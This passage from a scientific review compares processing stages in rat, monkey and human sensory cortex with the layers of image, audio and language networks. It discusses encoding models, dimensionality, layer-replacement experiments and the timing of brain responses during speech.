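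The fall in dimension depends on a single step between two areas, and it is much smaller than in image classifiers. The estimates use only ten objects and 380 vectors, a narrow sample of what rats can see. Spike counts also remain noisy after averaging, and noise raises local estimates of dimension, so differences in noise between areas could affect the ranking. The pathway continues past LL to at least one more area, TO, which *Neural discriminability in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2015) found to best match rats' behaviour in a shape task. Measuring the dimension in TO would show whether the fall continues.

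The loss of brightness information also affects how well one can decode objects. Piasini and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies*, explain that decoding works better from LI and LL than from V1 when the objects have similar brightness. When brightness differs, decoding works better from V1 than from LL, because brightness helps to identify the object. Whether decoding accuracy increases along the pathway therefore depends partly on which cues the experimenter leaves in the images.

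### The same measurements in VGG-16

Muratore and colleagues next looked for a similar loss of information in VGG-16. They sampled 250 units from each convolutional layer and from the final fully connected layers, and showed the network 1,500 photographs. For each unit, they estimated the mutual information between its activation and a property of the part of the image in its receptive field. This information can rise with depth without violating the data-processing inequality, because the inequality applies to a whole layer and not to a single unit.

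| Property | Change across the trained network |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Falls at every step, with a large loss in the first layer |
| Contrast | Peaks in the third convolutional layer, then falls sharply |
| Orientation of the main edge | Peaks in the fifth convolutional layer, then falls sharply |
| Corners | Peak in the fifth convolutional layer, then fall more gradually |
| Object category | Low for about half the depth, then rises towards the output |

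Brightness information is lost early because training produces many sets of weights that balance out. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 responds with 0 to two pixels of brightness 5 and also to two of brightness 9, since it registers only the difference between the two pixels. *Similar reformatting of object manifolds across rat visual cortex* (Muratore, 2022) reports that brightness information also declines in AlexNet.

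To test whether training causes the later losses, the researchers built hybrid networks that kept their trained weights up to a chosen layer and had random weights after it. Contrast information increased through the random convolutional layers, so the trained layers must remove it. Orientation information fell even in random layers after the fifth, probably because deeper units respond to larger parts of the image, but it fell less than in the fully trained network. Training therefore causes earlier layers to concentrate information about these features in individual units and later layers to remove it.

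The random networks lack most of these trends, which suggests that the similarities don't come from the design features that convolutional networks borrow from biology. The match with cortex is looser for corners. The share of rat neurons tuned to more than one orientation, which may reflect sensitivity to corners, increases from V1 to the higher areas. Muratore and colleagues roughly equate the rat areas with layers 5 to 8 of VGG-16, where information about corners has already peaked. The two measures are different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, and the researchers claim only that the broad trends agree.

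The VGG-16 results also give little support for a single boundary between encoding and re-coding. Information about contrast, orientation and category changes at different depths, as one would expect if each feature helps to build the next and is then no longer needed.

### Cortex is not a simple chain

Connections between cortical areas run in both directions. Feedforward signals enter an area in the middle of its six layers of cells and leave from the upper layers, while feedback to earlier areas leaves from the lower layers. V1 therefore begins the pathway but also receives signals from later areas. Some connections also skip areas, such as those that run directly from V1 to V4. Transformers have similar bypasses in the residual stream, so bypasses alone don't rule out stages. Feedback is a bigger problem, because an ordinary transformer has no feedback while it processes a single token.

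How much feedback matters depends on the task. DiCarlo and colleagues think the simplest hypothesis is that rapid recognition doesn't require feedback between areas, since information about the object is usually present in the first 50 milliseconds of IT's response. They expect feedback to matter more when a scene is ambiguous or cluttered. They also discuss the view that higher areas use feedback to help earlier ones interpret weak evidence, such as a faint edge. The cortex could therefore work much like a feedforward network for about the first 150 milliseconds and quite differently afterwards.

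Even in that first period, the responses of the four areas from V1 to IT overlap. Each of the three steps between them takes about 10 milliseconds, so V1 begins responding only about 30 milliseconds before IT. If each area responds for at least 50 milliseconds, all four are active together for at least 20. In a feedforward network, by contrast, one layer finishes its computation for an input before the next begins.

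Sensory cortex also has no evident final stage that restores the input format. IT doesn't rebuild the image in the format of the retina, as an autoencoder would. Feedback carries signals back towards V1, but it passes through the same areas while they are still processing the image, so it can't be a late stage like an autoencoder's decoder.

### Do decision and motor areas do the decoding?

By this definition, a decoding stage only has to produce the output format, and an animal's output is movement, so it makes sense to look for decoding beyond sensory cortex. Muratore and colleagues argue that the last layers of an image classifier are so specialized for their task that they correspond better to regions involved in memory and decisions, such as the prefrontal cortex, than to visual areas. They expect representations in those regions to have as few dimensions as those in a classifier's final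 layers, but they had no recordings from those regions to test this.

The case against a separate decoding stage after IT is that IT already represents objects in a form that lets a weighted sum of neural responses identify them, even when the animal is only looking and has not been trained on them. If IT is therefore the counterpart of an image classifier's last hidden layer, very little decoding remains. Unlike a classifier's last layers, which always perform the same task on an image, decision areas have to combine what the animal sees with what it remembers and wants, so the same object can lead to different actions.

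Motor areas are a better candidate for a decoding stage than decision areas, because they turn a chosen action into commands for muscles. The comparison with language models is still loose, since muscle commands, unlike output tokens, don't share the input's format. One could test the idea by training animals to report the same objects in two ways, such as an eye movement and a lever press, while recording from areas along the path from sensory to motor cortex. If there is a separate decoding stage, the code for an object should be the same for both movements in areas before that stage and differ between them in areas after it.

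## Do network layers correspond to cortical areas?

Muratore and colleagues compared cortex and VGG-16 by measuring the same quantities in each. Many neuroscientists compare networks and brains more directly, by testing how well each layer of a network predicts activity in each brain area. If early layers best predict early areas and late layers best predict late ones, the network and the brain may process information in a similar order. Researchers have found this pattern in vision and hearing, and a related one in language, but they disagree about what it means.

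### How a brain-prediction model works

A brain-prediction model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the activations in one layer of a network. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard name, "encoding model". The name does not refer to a network's encoding stage, since researchers can build such a model from any layer.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, describe a typical procedure. They used fMRI recordings of people listening to 165 natural sounds, each two seconds long. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers ran the same sounds through a network and averaged each unit's activation over time, because the fMRI signal is too slow to follow changes within a sound. Then, for each voxel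 and each layer, they used 83 of the sounds to find the weights w that minimize

Σ (y_s − w · x_s)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y_s is the voxel's response to sound s, and x_s is the vector of the layer's activations. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. A layer can have thousands of units, so without a penalty many sets of weights could fit all 83 responses exactly, including the noise. The researchers then predicted the responses to the other 82 sounds and compared the predictions with the recordings. They repeated this for ten random divisions of the sounds and corrected the scores for noise in the recordings. The layer with the highest score is the voxel's best layer.

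A high score means that some weighted sum of the layer's units rises and falls with the voxel's response. Tuckute and colleagues point out that a layer can score high even if it contains many features that the brain lacks, because the regression gives these little weight. Even the features that help predict the response may only be correlated with those in the brain.

Reporting only the best layer for each area can also hide how well the other layers predict it. Suppose three successive layers predict 40%, 20% and 10% of the variance in one area, and 30%, 31% and 30% in another. The first area clearly matches the first layer. The procedure assigns the second area to the second layer, but the other two layers predict it almost as well.

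Representational similarity analysis compares a layer with a brain area without fitting weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers compute how much the two responses differ in the brain area and how much they differ in the layer, then correlate the two sets of differences. Because the method uses all of a layer's features, irrelevant ones can lower the score.

### The original match in vision

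In an influential 2014 comparison, Yamins and colleagues found that the variance their model explained shifted from V1 towards IT between its first and top layers, according to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*. Güçlü and van Gerven reported a similar gradient in people in 2015. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports that the lower layers of image classifiers usually best predict V1, intermediate layers V2 to V4, and deep layers IT. One interpretation is that later areas need more processing steps, and that the earlier representations arise on the way to the final one.

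Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, scored 29 networks on how well the order of their layers matched the order of visual areas. Networks that were better at recognizing images tended to have lower scores, which suggests that recognizing objects may not require the brain's order. When the researchers altered the networks, they found that two design features were critical for a high score: a single path from input to output, and units that combine information from a large part of the image.

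### Replacing a layer's activity with brain activity

In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) argue that a layer's ability to predict a brain area's activity is too weak a test of correspondence. They reason that if the two correspond, the network should still recognize the object when activity from the brain area replaces the layer's own.

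The researchers gave VGG-16 the same images that people or monkeys had seen while their brain activity was recorded, and fitted a linear map from the recordings of one brain area to the activations of one layer. For new images, they used this map to convert brain activity into activations, inserted these into the layer and ran the rest of the network without giving it the image. Recordings from an animal looking at a car should then make the network output "car".

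In two sets of human fMRI recordings, activity from every visual area, even V1, produced the best recognition when fed into the network's later layers. V1 should have matched an early layer. Recordings from neurons in V4 and IT of macaque monkeys gave the same result. The images shown to the monkeys did not fit the network's categories, so Sexton and Love compared the network's output from the neural recordings with its output from the original image. The usual prediction method recovered the usual order from the same monkey recordings, so the disagreement comes from the test rather than the data.

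Both results can be true of the same area. Suppose 95% of the variation in an area's activity reflects edges and 5% reflects the object's category. A layer that detects edges can predict up to 95% of the variation, so the area will match an early layer. But the remaining 5% may be enough for a late layer to identify the object.

Sexton and Love propose that the category information in early areas comes from feedback. They checked this on the monkey recordings with Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. In overall firing, V4 influenced IT before IT influenced V4. The order was reversed when they measured how well each area's activity could drive the network to the right output. Later, influence ran in both directions on both measures. This suggests that areas in the visual pathway may be ordered during the first sweep of activity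 but less clearly so afterwards.

A late layer mainly needs category information, whereas an early layer needs the details of the whole image. Coarse recordings might therefore be good enough to drive a late layer but not an early one, even if V1 and the early layer used the same code. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires recordings good enough to support it. They also found that VGG-16 tends to remove added noise from layer to layer instead of amplifying it. In addition, their method finds matches with early layers when the data source is an image instead of brain activity. This last result shows that the method works with complete data, but not that fMRI captures enough of V1's activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early areas contain some category information, and weaker evidence that V1 doesn't resemble an early layer.

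### Accurate predictions without a sequence of areas

A network trained to recognize objects might match the brain's order only because its own layers form a sequence. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain activity to test whether a sequence is necessary. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner.

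One network had a single branch and learned to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. Another had four separate branches, each trained on one area. Every voxel could draw on all the layers of its branch. The researchers then looked for three kinds of hierarchy:

| Kind of hierarchy | What it means | Single branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Later areas need more processing steps | Yes | No |
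| Entailment | Features for later areas build on those for earlier areas | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Integration | Later areas respond to larger parts of the image | Yes | Yes |

In the single-branch network, the unique contribution of the lower half of the layers fell from about 60% for V1 to about 30% for V4. In the four-branch network, it was about 75% for V1 to V3 and over 90% for V4, so predicting V4 didn't require the deeper layers. The two networks predicted V1 to V3 almost equally well, and the four-branch network did slightly better on V4. The four-branch network had more adjustable parameters, but neither design had a clear advantage when the researchers gave both the same number.

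This could also explain the original match. Units in deeper layers of a convolutional network respond to larger parts of the image, as do neurons in later visual areas. V4 will therefore tend to match deeper layers in a single-branch network, whether or not its features take more steps to compute. The two design features that Nonaka and colleagues found critical fit this explanation well.

The result doesn't show that the four visual areas work independently. St-Yves and colleagues note that deleting the V1 branch of their network would not affect the others, whereas removing V1 from the brain would eliminate activity in V2 to V4. Their models also explained only 37% to 78% of the variance that any model could explain, so more accurate models might reveal a difference between the two designs. The comparison also leaves out IT, where extra processing steps would probably matter most.

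Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined another network trained on brain activity, which predicts how the mouse visual system responds to video. Different moving patterns produced clearly separate responses in the mouse retina, but the network's first layer mixed them together. Its early layers also had a large group of units, absent from the retina, that responded strongly to everything. A later, recurrent part of the network, which carries information forward in time, matched V1 most closely. The next layer had many highly specialized units, unlike anything in the recordings. The network predicted the brain's responses well without going through the same intermediate steps.

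### High dimensionality and the defenders' replies

Elmoznino and Bonner have linked accurate brain predictions to high dimensionality, which can raise a layer's score even if the network and the brain don't process information in the same sequence. Suppose a voxel's response is the sum of ten independent features that vary equally. A layer that represents four of them can predict at most 40% of the variance, and a layer that represents eight can predict up to 80%. The second layer will predict the response better regardless of its position in the network or how many irrelevant features it also contains.

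This objection is stronger against claims about a single best layer than against an ordered match between layers and areas. If one layer scored highest only because it had the most dimensions, we would expect it to score highest for every area. The number of dimensions alone can't explain why one layer best matches V1 and another best matches IT.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2026) further supports an ordered match. It compares 17 vision transformers with the Natural Scenes recordings using representational similarity analysis, which has no fitted weights that could exploit extra dimensions. Early visual cortex matched the shallowest layers best, while a lateral region sensitive to people and animals matched the deepest. The best-matching layer generally became deeper from the back of the brain towards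 the front.

Using transformers also weakens the objection about the size of the image region each unit responds to. This region grows gradually with depth in convolutional networks, but *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that even the lower layers of vision transformers combine information from across the image. The region may still grow with depth in transformers, so a stricter test would compare layers after equalizing its size.

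The new results don't fit a simple chain of areas, however. A ventral region involved in scene layout matched layers at many depths about equally well, and early visual cortex seemed to lead into two routes, one towards this region and one towards the lateral region. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used the best-matching layers to decide which way the connections in their diagram point, so the diagram isn't independent evidence for the order of the areas. They also caution that it doesn't show cause and effect. The two routes depended on the images too, appearing again in a second dataset with rich scenes but not in a third that mostly showed isolated objects.

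The training task also affected the match. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, still resembled early visual cortex even in their deeper layers, presumably because they have to reproduce visual detail. As with iGPT, the late layers reflect what the network has to output.

### Hearing: a match in many models but not all

Tuckute and colleagues tested whether the match extends to hearing, using nine existing audio networks and ten of their own. All ten of their own networks, but only about half of the existing ones, made better predictions than a hand-built model of how auditory cortex filters sound. Some of the networks that did worse had been trained on large amounts of data and performed their own tasks well.

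In most of the networks, middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, which handles basic features such as frequency, while deep layers best predicted the regions around it. The overall pattern of accuracy was similar in two groups of listeners totaling 28 people. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* also reports that deeper layers of networks trained on speech correlated better with higher-order auditory cortex.

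The researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer to erase what the networks had learned. Every shuffled network predicted brain activity less well than the hand-built model, so having many layers to choose from can't by itself explain the good predictions. Dimensionality could still play a role, because shuffling may also change how many dimensions a layer uses.

Training networks on speech in background noise gave better predictions than training them on clear speech, and training on several tasks gave the best predictions overall. Matching layers to regions is a less demanding test here than in vision, because it mainly involves putting two levels of cortex in order. Random matching would give the right order half the time, so the evidence comes from agreement among many networks.

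### Language: the middle layers predict best

In language models, by contrast, the middle layers usually predict brain activity better than the early or late ones. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tried to explain why. They used layers of three OPT models and one Pythia model to predict the recorded brain activity of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts.

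The layers that best predicted brain activity also had the highest intrinsic dimension. Averaged over voxels, the correlation between a layer's dimension and its prediction score ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the four models. Primary auditory cortex was an exception, as expected of an area that processes sound more than meaning. In Pythia, both measures came to peak at layer 13 during training.

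Cheng and Antonello also trained a tuned lens to predict the next token from each layer. In the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and the lens's error began to fall sharply at the same layer. They propose that the model first builds an abstract description of the text and then turns it into a prediction, and that only the first phase makes the model resemble the brain. The similarity between layers, measured with CKA, also changed at about the same depth, although more gradually in Pythia.

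The fall in the lens's error is stronger evidence than the high correlations, because the error measures something other than dimension. Two curves that both peak in the middle will correlate strongly whatever the reason for each peak, and extra dimensions can themselves help a regression. One could test whether the extra dimensions explain the result by giving the regression the same number of dimensions from every layer and checking whether the middle layers still perform best.

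The match between networks and brain signals can also peak in the middle layers of vision models. Du and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using brain signals recorded from outside the head to identify which of 200 images a person had seen. Matching the signals to an intermediate layer of a vision model, instead of its final one, improved accuracy by 22% to 58%. They chose the layer using the test images, so these figures may be too high. They suggest that such recordings mix simple visual features with more abstract ones, as intermediate layers do. A recording that blends several steps of processing could therefore match the middle of a network best even if each step matched a different layer.

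### Matching layers to moments instead of areas

fMRI is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes a word. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, instead used electrodes that doctors had placed on the brains of nine epilepsy patients. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast while the researchers recorded their brain activity. For each electrode and each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the researchers fitted separate regressions for moments from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They reduced every layer to 50 dimensions first, so no layer could win simply by giving the regression more inputs.

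They then found the moment at which each layer predicted the brain best. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers tended to peak later:

| Region | Correlation between layer number and time of peak |
|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near auditory cortex | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 0.93 |

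In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. Peaks before a word may reflect the listener's expectations or the brain's continuing response to earlier words. The order was similar with Llama 2.

A simple blend could produce the same order if early layers mostly represented the previous word and late layers the current one. The researchers tested this by mixing the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions to create artificial layers. The real layers gave a significantly higher correlation between depth and time than the artificial ones. A simple blend is therefore unlikely, but neighbouring layers are so similar that 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent observations would.

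This result differs from the original match in vision because a single area matched the whole sequence of layers, early layers first and late layers a few hundred milliseconds later. That would be unexpected if each layer corresponded to its own area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that each language area may work more like a recurrent network, which reuses the same connections over time. Looped language models are roughly similar, since they reuse the same layers for successive steps.

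### An ordered match doesn't require separate stages

A network whose features change gradually from layer to layer can still match the brain's areas in the correct order. Suppose the features change by the same small amount at each of 40 layers, and four successive brain areas most resemble layers 5, 15, 25 and 35. The matches are in order even though nothing in the network changes abruptly. The divisions in this case come from the borders that neuroscientists drew between the areas.

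A correlation between layer and time could also arise without separate stages. If each layer peaked 10 milliseconds after the one before, the correlation would be exactly 1, with no boundary anywhere. Separate stages should produce steps, with one group of layers peaking together and the next group peaking noticeably later. Goldstein and colleagues found that some groups of layers did peak together. They suggest that this could reflect transitions within language areas, but it could also be because their measurements were too coarse to separate the layers. They also cite studies in which a layer's function changed with the input or the length of the context, which would make it harder to assign each layer a fixed role.

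Researchers could look for such steps by reporting every layer's score at each moment, not just the best layer. An intervention would be more convincing. Sexton and Love have already inserted recordings from 10-millisecond windows into a late layer of VGG-16. Inserting each window into every layer would show whether the layer that best accepts the activity moves gradually deeper over time or jumps from one group of layers to another, provided the recordings contain enough detail to drive the early layers.
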